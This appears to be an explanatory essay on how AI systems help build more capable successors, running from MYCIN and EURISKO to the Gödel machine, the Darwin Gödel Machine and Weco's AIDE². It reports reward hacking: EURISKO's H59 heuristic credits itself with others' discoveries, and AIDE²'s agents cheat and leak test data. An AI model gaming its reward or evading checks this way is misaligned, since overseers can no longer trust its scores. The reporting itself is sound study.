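# How AI models can train more capable successors without rewriting their own code

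## Rules, weights and how a network is trained

Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next. The idea dates from a time when people wrote out an AI program's instructions by hand, so they naturally pictured a self-improving machine as a program that found weaknesses in its own source code and rewrote the lines responsible. Researchers call such direct editing self-modification. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, did a version of it on its own rules.

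Very little of a modern AI system's ability comes from instructions that programmers typed. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training process sets these numbers rather than a programmer, and making a better model means running a training process to set new ones. AI models can also run this process. In 2026, AI agents (language models that act over many steps by running commands, writing files and reading the results) trained other language models from scratch.

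A model with new weights is a successor if an earlier model did a substantial part of the work of training it. The earlier model doesn't have to change its own code or weights. Cases differ in how much the AI and people each contributed, and in whether the new model ended up more capable than the earlier one. Judging these cases requires some understanding of what a training run involves. The easiest place to start is with the older kind of program, which follows written rules that anyone can read.

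### Rules that people write

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for patients with bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its builders, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of a subject, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to the case at hand.

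Under Rule 36 in MYCIN's knowledge base, if an organism is gram-negative (as shown by a laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is a bacterium of the genus *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When the laboratory results are doubtful, MYCIN takes the least certain of the three conditions and weakens the conclusion to match. van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints the rule in both English and LISP, MYCIN's programming language. The last line of the LISP version is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY BACTEROIDES TALLY .6)`. An engineer who thinks the evidence is weaker only has to change .6 to .4.

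MYCIN grew to about 500 such rules. To identify an organism, the inference engine retrieves every rule whose conclusion is about identity and checks its conditions. If it can't yet tell whether a condition is true, it looks for other rules that would settle it, and if those fail it prints a question for the physician. Each conclusion therefore comes from a chain of numbered rules that a person can trace.

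*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a full trace of an expert correcting the rules of a program called MYCIN. MYCIN had listed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of an infection, and the expert disagreed. A helper program called TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the conclusion, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for that organism when its stain, shape and oxygen needs fit and its broader category is unknown. The expert accepted the rule but thought MYCIN should have worked out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then showed two rules that might have reached that category, but neither applied to this patient, so the expert concluded that a rule was missing. The expert typed in, in English, that if the infection is primary bacteremia and the site is one of the sterile sites, there is evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.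 This became Rule 383. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule beforehand, so the search was tidier than a real one would be, but the procedure was the same.

Industry used the same method. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, or XCON, to process customers' orders for VAX-11/780 computers. R1 worked out which parts were missing and how everything fitted together. Under one rule, roughly, if a disk drive with two ports has no controller and two controllers of the right type are idle, the program connects the drive to both and records that the two controllers belong together. In the paper *R1*, McDermott (1980) counted 772 rules in the program. When an expert spotted a mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and changed it or split it in two. In a formal test on 50 orders, six experts found 12 errors in the program's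 knowledge. After the rules responsible were fixed, R1 configured all the orders correctly.

It is easy to imagine systems like these modifying themselves. LISP makes no sharp distinction between a program and its data, so one piece of a program can read and edit another as if it were a list. MYCIN already contained meta-rules, which reorder or discard other rules before the engine tries them, and a program that writes new rules would be a small extension of this. The supply of knowledge was the limit, because each rule had to come from a person who could put the knowledge into words, and van Melle reports that experts often found this hard. The rules were also a burden to maintain. XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, about half of them changed every year, and it became steadily harder to alter.

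### What a network stores instead

A neural network is made of neurons rather than rules about rods or disk drives. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, which in the simplest version replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 1, 0 and 2 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs, so its weights form a table, called a matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input. A layer of 4,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has a matrix of four million weights. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Without the fixed function in between, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single matrix.

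A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, sends the lists through its layers, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

The smallest complete example is *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It is a single file of 200 lines of Python that both trains and runs a GPT, the type of network behind most current language models. Karpathy adds that "Everything else is just efficiency." The program learns from 32,000 first names and then invents new ones, letter by letter. It has 4,192 weights, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). The program handles 27 symbols, the letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name, and represents each by 16 numbers. One 27 × 16 matrix turns symbols into numbers, and another of the same size turns numbers back into scores for symbols. A 16 ×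 16 matrix records position within the name. Four more of that size let the network combine the current letter with earlier ones, which is called attention. Two matrices of 16 × 64 and 64 × 16 hold the ordinary neurons. The total is 432 + 432 + 256 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 4,192.

Large models have the same kinds of parts in far greater numbers, but the program that runs them hardly grows. Karpathy's *llama2.c* runs models of the Llama 2 design, which Meta released in 2023, from a single file of fewer than a thousand lines. A beginners' walk-through, Ecosyste.ms' *llama2.c for Dummies*, counts seven matrix multiplications in each layer, and these make up most of the program's work. One version, *runq.c*, uses one-byte weights and is 1,396 lines long, or 51.6 kilobytes. The smallest Llama 2 model has about seven billion weights, which at one byte each take up about seven gigabytes, more than 130,000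 times the size of the program.

This proportion is the main reason the old picture of self-improvement fits modern systems badly. A model that rewrote those 1,396 lines could make itself faster but would gain little else, because its ability is in the weights. The same program produces fluent answers with one file of weights and gibberish with another.

### One step of training by hand

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. It does this through gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

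A network with one weight is enough to show how training works. The network multiplies its input x by the weight w, which starts at 0.5. The only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 3. The loss is the square of the error.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | w · x = 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Loss | (1 − 3)² | 4 |
| Gradient | 2 · x · (prediction − target) = 2 × 2 × (−2) | −8 |
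| New weight | 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) | 1.3 |
| New prediction | 1.3 × 2 | 2.6 |
| New loss | (2.6 − 3)² | 0.16 |

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. A value of −8 means that raising w by a thousandth lowers the loss by about eight thousandths, so w should go up. The 0.1 is the learning rate, a setting that controls how far w moves. A second step takes w to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064, and further steps bring w closer to 1.5, the exact answer.

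If the learning rate is too high, training can increase the loss instead of reducing it. At 0.3, the first step would move w from 0.5 to 2.9, the prediction would overshoot to 5.8, and the loss would rise from 4 to 7.84. Each later step would increase the loss further. The learning rate is part of the training recipe, the combination of data, network design, settings and code that defines a run. People who train models spend much of their time on such settings.

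A person chose the example, the loss and the learning rate, and the training arithmetic then produced the value 1.3. In MYCIN, by contrast, an expert supplied the corresponding number, the 0.6 in Rule 36, from their own judgment.

### From one weight to billions

Real networks have many layers, and a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation handles this by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. If the example above had a second weight of 2 after the first, the input 2 would become 0.5 × 2 = 1 after the first weight and 2 × 1 = 2 after the second, one short of the target. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction would be 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. The slope for the second weight is the prediction's slope times that weight's input, or −2 × 1 = −2. The slope for the first weight is the prediction's slope times the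 second weight, −2 × 2 = −4, times the first weight's input, which gives −4 × 2 = −8. Each layer's calculation reuses the slope passed back from the layer after it, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight in the network and takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards.

Training also lowers a language model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. In microgpt, random weights spread the probability about evenly over 27 symbols, so the loss starts at about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27. The Daily Compress reports that it falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps. That is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 11 symbols, which is roughly what you would expect from a program that has learned which letters tend to follow which in names.

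microgpt takes one name per step. Large runs average the gradient over a batch, often of millions of tokens, partly because one example gives an erratic direction and partly because the chips can process many examples at once.

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights (parameters) and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, which makes two operations, and in about four on the way back. The formula leaves out some of the cost of attention over long texts. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, N should count only the weights that the token meets.

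For a model with seven billion weights trained on two trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2×10¹² = 8.4×10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six and a half years to do this, and a thousand such chips would need about two and a half days. Training the largest models takes far more computation, and the cost of each run can slow a chain of successors.

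Most of this arithmetic goes into pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a network learns to predict text from a huge collection. The resulting base model can continue a document in almost any style, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question or follow an instruction. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or specialist. One part of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further gradient descent on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score, called a reward, may come from people, another model, or a verifier, which is a check of whether an output is right, such as a program's tests.

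### Why hand-editing is a poor route to ability

If the ability lies in the weights, a clever enough model might be able to improve itself by editing them directly, much as McDermott repaired R1. Small edits of this kind are possible. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. It treats one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table that takes in a list of numbers standing for, for example, the Eiffel Tower and returns a list that encodes facts about the tower. ROME adds a correction to the matrix so that the same input yields an output that leads the model to place the tower in Rome. The correction is the product of one column of numbers and one row, built so that it responds strongly to the Eiffel Tower's list and hardly at all to others. The edited model places the tower in Rome even when the question is reworded.

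That is impressive, but it is about as much as a rule edit in MYCIN would have done. The editor has to know the new fact already, and ROME even uses gradient descent to find the right output list. Skill at algebra or programming is also unlikely to be stored in one row of a table that an editor could correct.

A further obstacle, which for years looked nearly insurmountable, was that nobody could tell what most neurons did. A single neuron would respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Work from 2026 has changed this considerably. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as it does artificial features, which researchers had trained separate networks to extract. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability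 company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new claim a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

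*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model by switching off, for each token, the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the sub-networks that the token passed through. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on a small share of those neurons for any one token. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The two papers' results are compatible, but the number matters more than the share to someone hoping to edit a model by hand,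 because they would have to read that many neurons.

The work closest to the question of editing is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which are related to the fact. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Silencing that neuron to remove knowledge of the tool would also interfere with what the model knows about the Gospel's author.

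A person or a model can now read a fair amount of what is inside a network, but this does not mean that either can write a better one. To improve a model's algebra by hand, an editor would have to know whether to raise or lower each of billions of weights, and by how much, without spoiling the other things that weight helps to do. The gradient on a large set of algebra problems gives the direction for all the weights at once. Better reading may still make hand edits more useful for narrow purposes such as removing a bad habit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons they had picked out could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could, though steering brings out what a model can already do. A hand editor would also want a full parts list for a large model, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team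 priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from that long-term aim towards safety uses within 18 months.

### What a model can supply to a training run

Engineers produce capable models without being able to explain how the models work. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the mathematics of a trained network is fully understood, but the reasons for its behaviour are not. An AI system can likewise train a successor without understanding its own weights. It needs data, a loss or reward, a script and compute, as any training run does, and it can supply or arrange each of them.

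The most obvious thing a model can supply for training its successor is data. microgpt's data was a text file of 32,000 names, which a language model could have written. For larger systems, a model can write practice problems with worked solutions, sample conversations or descriptions of images, and it can filter out the bad parts of text that people wrote. Game-playing programs generate data by playing. It is hard to say whether a successor can learn from such data to do anything that the model that produced it could not, and the answer depends heavily on whether something other than that model checks the data.

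A model can provide the loss or reward by writing the tests that a program must pass, or by judging which of two answers is better. Its mistakes do more harm here than elsewhere, because training optimizes the network for whatever score it is given. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward, is always a risk, whether a person or a model set the measure.

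The training script is ordinary code, which current language models write well. It contains the design of the network, the settings and the loop that performs the training steps. A better script can produce better weights from the same data and chips, so an agent that edits the script may well contribute to a more capable successor. Its edits change the process that makes the next model, not the agent's own program.

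A model can write every ingredient of training except compute. An agent with access to a cluster can still start a job, watch the loss, stop a run that is going wrong and restart one that has crashed. But somebody has to own the chips and pay for the electricity, and so far that has generally been a company or a university.

A training run can start from scratch or from existing weights. Fine-tuning starts with a copy of a trained model and adjusts it further. The copy keeps the original's size and usually its design, and it retains everything learned in pre-training, so fine-tuning can work with little data. By the 6 × N × D formula, fine-tuning the seven-billion-weight model on ten million tokens takes 4.2×10¹⁷ operations, or about 18 minutes on the single chip that would have needed six and a half years for pre-training. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those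 of the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pre-training. They studied small test models with planted faults, such as a hidden trigger, so the finding may not apply to long and expensive post-training. It does fit the common experience that fine-tuning redirects existing abilities well but is slower to create new ones.

Training a fresh network starts with random weights and a loss equivalent to microgpt's initial 3.3. It costs far more than fine-tuning but allows changes that fine-tuning does not, such as more layers or a different design altogether. The new network doesn't use the earlier model's weights, so the earlier model can influence it only through the data it wrote, the scores it gave or the script it improved. Both fine-tuning and training a fresh network produce a successor in a new file of weights and leave the old file unchanged.

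## Programs that rewrite their own code

The argument that machines could build better machines came before programs that edit their own source code received much attention. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

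Good's argument applies whether the better machine comes from new hardware, a new program or, in today's terms, a new set of weights. Its weak point is the prediction of an "explosion". Each improvement might be harder than the one before, even for a machine that designs better than any person, and progress would then slow down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a narrower version of the idea, called "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines this as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Good's machine starts above human level, but a seed AI could start with very little intelligence and pass human level after many rewrites. Yudkowsky contrasted this with people, who learn and practise but have never rewritten the brain that does the learning. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving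 Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the wish for self-improving software back to the beginnings of computer science.

For a seed AI to work, a fairly simple program has to produce good changes to itself often enough that each one helps with the next. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University started trying to build something like this in 1976 and found it much harder than he had expected.

### How AM found mathematics by editing Lisp

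Lenat's doctoral program, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), explored elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how two of these heuristics together led AM to prime numbers. One was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. The other was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in one hour, including arithmetic and the fact that a number factors into primes in only one way.

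AM stored the definition of each concept as a short function in the programming language Lisp. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a set of sets, whose definition is essentially `(AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set)))`. This code checks that s is a set and that every member of s is also a set. To generalize the concept, AM could replace Set with List in both places. The new code checks for a list whose members are all lists, which is a sensible mathematical idea. AM would record it as a new concept and might later look for examples, all without needing to understand what a set or a list is.

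Lenat and John Seely Brown published an explanation of why such blind edits worked so well. Lisp is based on the mathematics of functions, so a short piece of Lisp tends to express a simple mathematical idea, and a small change to it tends to express a related one. AM was searching among small Lisp programs, many of which happened to express interesting mathematics. The same method would have failed in another representation, such as compiled machine code, where changing one byte would usually have caused a crash. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concludes more generally that a discovery program needs a close match between the form and the meaning of what it edits.

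The match didn't last because AM built new concepts out of old ones. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to code that long rarely produces a meaningful concept. After about 200 discoveries, AM began producing concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Nobody tested this explanation properly. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers hadn't run follow-up studies on what caused its successes and failures. Longer definitions do account for the drop in the hit rate, but other things might too, such as heuristics that Lenat had written for sets and not for numbers.

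### Heuristics that changed other heuristics

Lenat at first blamed the heuristics. The obvious remedy was a program that could find new heuristics the way AM had found new concepts, and this became EURISKO. For years its results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some longer than a page of Lisp, so EURISKO began with an even worse version of the problem that had stopped AM.

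Lenat solved this by breaking the code into small labelled pieces called slots. Many heuristics ended by printing something, for instance, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands into it. Over six years the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Each slot's label also determined what kind of code belonged there, so a change had a reasonable chance of making sense.

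EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record in the same form as any other concept. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower, more careful test, and others held its actions, its creator's name and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic could therefore operate on another heuristic as it would on the concept of a prime number. The program repeatedly chose a task from its lists, ran the heuristics that applied and recorded how each heuristic performed.

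For example, EURISKO's heuristic H12 had succeeded many times, and a general rule recommended trying to generalize anything with such a record. EURISKO did so by replacing AND with OR in H12's quick test, so that meeting any one of the conditions was enough. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in the IF slots of a heuristic. It applied these rules only some of the time while it gathered records on them, and eventually made the AND/OR rule permanent, a small improvement in how it revised its own heuristics.

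EURISKO also edited its own Lisp code, which is closer to what people mean by a seed AI. Lisp has two tests of sameness: EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether their contents match, which can take longer. EURISKO compared examples of both and conjectured, correctly, that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally made the code faster, but most of the replacements introduced bugs.

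Lenat had stored EURISKO's main control loop in editable form too, so that the program could rewrite it. According to Lenat, this "has always resulted in bugs", partly because EURISKO wasn't good enough at programming. He compared a large program to a structure of thousands of parts in unstable equilibrium, where any random push is likely to break something. EURISKO succeeded at programming only where he had already divided the code into slots.

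### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success came in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Players in its national tournament each had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters, such as armour, agility and fuel. The designers had modelled the game on a computer and believed the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships.

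Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to what most human entrants would bring. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It turned each difference into a candidate design rule, checked the candidates against records of earlier battles and built new fleets to decide between the rules that passed. The successful rules then guided the next round of alterations. According to Johnson, EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

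The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, four exchanges of fire reduced the enemy from 20 ships to one and EURISKO's fleet from 96 to 46. The fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship. EURISKO's fleet also included one tiny, very agile ship that hardly anything could hit. That idea came from a simulation in which one side's only surviving ship was a lifeboat that no weapon could hit, round after round.

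EURISKO's fleet won the tournament in July 1981, although Lenat had never played the game. The organizers changed the rules, banning the repair of damaged ships among other things, and announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Some of EURISKO's general rules still applied. One of them, which recommended nearly, but not quite, extreme solutions, quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were fast and completely unarmoured, the opposite of the year before, and the fleet won again. The organizers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped entering.

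The second victory is better evidence than the first, because the heuristics carried over to a changed game. Lenat admitted that they didn't carry over to naval warfare. EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

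Lenat also did much of the work. He supplied the description of the game and the first fleet, and EURISKO came up with the unusual designs and most of the design rules. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he read the results, rewarded the heuristics he liked and removed those that looked wrong. Without this regular clean-up, the program would have lost a lot of time to its own errors. Lenat divided the credit 60/40 between himself and the program and thought that neither could have won alone.

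### Why EURISKO stalled

One new EURISKO heuristic, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999, nearly the maximum, but Lenat couldn't see why it was so useful. He monitored it and found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was a case of reward hacking decades before language models. It was hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard written in it. Lenat eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another heuristic stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. When EURISKO applied it, that heuristic was among the first to be deleted.

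A bigger problem for EURISKO than cheating was that its progress depended on its representation, which it could rarely extend on its own. As in AM, long runs produced longer code unless new kinds of slots kept the pieces short. EURISKO needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. It sometimes invented one, for example by splitting an overfull list of a circuit's parts into gates, wires and other types, but Lenat reports that it rarely created slots suited to a particular subject.

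EURISKO's results in mathematics were modest. After about 500 hours, it had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, though none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat concluded that the method suits little-explored fields where a computer can run the experiments itself and good ideas are fairly common. In the design of three-dimensional chips, EURISKO found an interesting device in about one of every 500 plausible candidates. Lenat wrote that at a rate of one in a billion, the task would have been infeasible in the 1980s. Haase observed in 1987 that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise had never appeared.

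### The Gödel machine and its proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was worth making, whereas EURISKO had to make a change to find out whether it helped. He named the machine after Kurt Gödel, whose theorems rest on mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine runs an ordinary program that acts in the world and earns reward. Alongside it runs a proof searcher, which starts from a set of axioms. These describe the computer, what its designers know of the environment, the machine's entire code (including the searcher) and its goal, which is a formula for the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates proofs in a systematic order and looks for a theorem of one kind:

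expected reward if the machine switches to the new program now > expected reward if it keeps the old program and goes on searching

Once the searcher proves this for a new program, the machine switches to it. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the condition is stricter than it looks because it includes the better rewrites that the machine might find by waiting. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A replacement would earn 11 points an hour, but it takes 20 hours to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and it has no proof searcher of its own. Switching now is worth 980 × 11 = 10,780 points, and never switching is worth 10,000. But if another five hours of searching would turn up a program that earns 12 points an hour, with the same installation time, then waiting is worth 5 ×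 10 + 975 × 12 = 11,750 points. The theorem that switching now to the 11-point program is better than waiting is therefore false, and a machine with sound axioms can't prove it. Because the proof must account for these alternatives, Schmidhuber could describe any rewrite the machine makes as globally optimal.

Both sides of the condition use the machine's current goal, so it would adopt a different goal only if doing so raised the expected reward under the current one. The proof guarantees that a rewrite serves the existing goal, but not that the goal is good. If the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the world, even a flawless proof can lead to a harmful change. Still, the proof provides far stronger assurance than anyone has when training a successor.

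Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a change to an AI system will be beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. Their example is a new testing tool for an agent that writes software. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even if it seems like an obvious improvement. A proof would need axioms about how a particular language model responds to the tool and what tasks the model will meet. Faster theorem provers would help with the search for a proof but wouldn't supply those axioms. Even in principle, the machine could miss rewrites that would have helped, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

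According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible implementation was found until powerful language-model agents arrived. Those agents rewrite their own code, but they test the changes rather than prove anything about them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The code that today's self-rewriting agents change is the scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. The model's weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, started with a very plain scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, then repeated the following steps 80 times:

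1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the archive's top two went on to 140 further tasks.
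5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

One experiment used tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix or extend existing Python projects, and a separate one used Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The archive is needed because the best agent sometimes descends from a worse one. In the SWE-bench run, two agents in the line that led to the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the line later outscored all earlier agents.

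Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with models and tasks that were not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks used in the search | Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
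| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

A good engineer might have made many of the same changes. The best agents could view part of a file by line number and replace a single string instead of the whole file. They made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and used another model to choose the best. On SWE-bench they scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose scores the benchmark's team had reproduced, but below the best closed systems. On Polyglot they scored far higher than Aider, which people had been developing against that benchmark for a year.

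The tests on other tasks matter because the search selects the agents with the highest scores, and some of those scores are partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The search on SWE-bench didn't use Polyglot, so the rise from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot is strong evidence that this search found generally useful features. The rise from 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench after a search on Polyglot is much weaker evidence. On 200 tasks it would mean 49 solved instead of 40, a difference that luck could explain.

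One comparison run tested whether the system was improving its ability to improve. The original agent wrote all the changes in this run, and scores rose early but levelled off well below the full system's. This suggests that better agents wrote better changes in the full system, at least for a while. A run without the archive also did worse than the full system, because a bad change to the latest agent made all further changes harder.

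People still supplied the tasks, the language model and the rules for choosing parents, and the agents could not change any of these. Later systems have loosened or refined parts of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents itself editable.

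### AIDE²

The company Weco makes AIDE, an agent that does machine-learning engineering. According to AI Engineer, an organization that runs conferences, AIDE searches a tree of candidate programs, running each one and building on the most promising. On July 14, 2026, Weco published results from AIDE², which applies the same kind of search to the agent itself.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and tests programs for machine-learning problems. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, evaluates each version on the same fixed budget, and keeps those that improve the score on a metric the inner agent can't see. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that the run took eight days and about 100 outer steps. It went through seven versions of the inner agent, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026*, so most steps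 apparently produced nothing worth keeping.

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) recounts that the final version beat a scaffold that Weco's experts had tuned by hand for two years. The search took eight days, about a ninetieth of that time. This comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because the experts' work presumably produced many of the ideas it could draw on, but the result is still striking. Weco calls it the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. The search improved an agent that does machine-learning research. For the process to speed itself up, the improved agent would also have to be better at the outer loop's job of rewriting agents.

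The inner agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34% over the run, although nobody had told the outer loop to reduce it. Cheating raises the score the inner agent can see but not the hidden one, so versions that cheated less had an advantage. The final rate was still high, so a hidden metric can keep cheating from influencing which versions are chosen without stopping each version from cheating on its own tasks.

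Restricting what an agent can reach may work better. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026), Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, described a search in which a loosely designed interface exposed the test data and the agent's programs leaked it in 13 ways. He said a strict interface reduced reward hacking to zero. Lenat had dealt with H59 in much the same way, by putting part of EURISKO's code out of the program's reach.

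### What a fixed model limits

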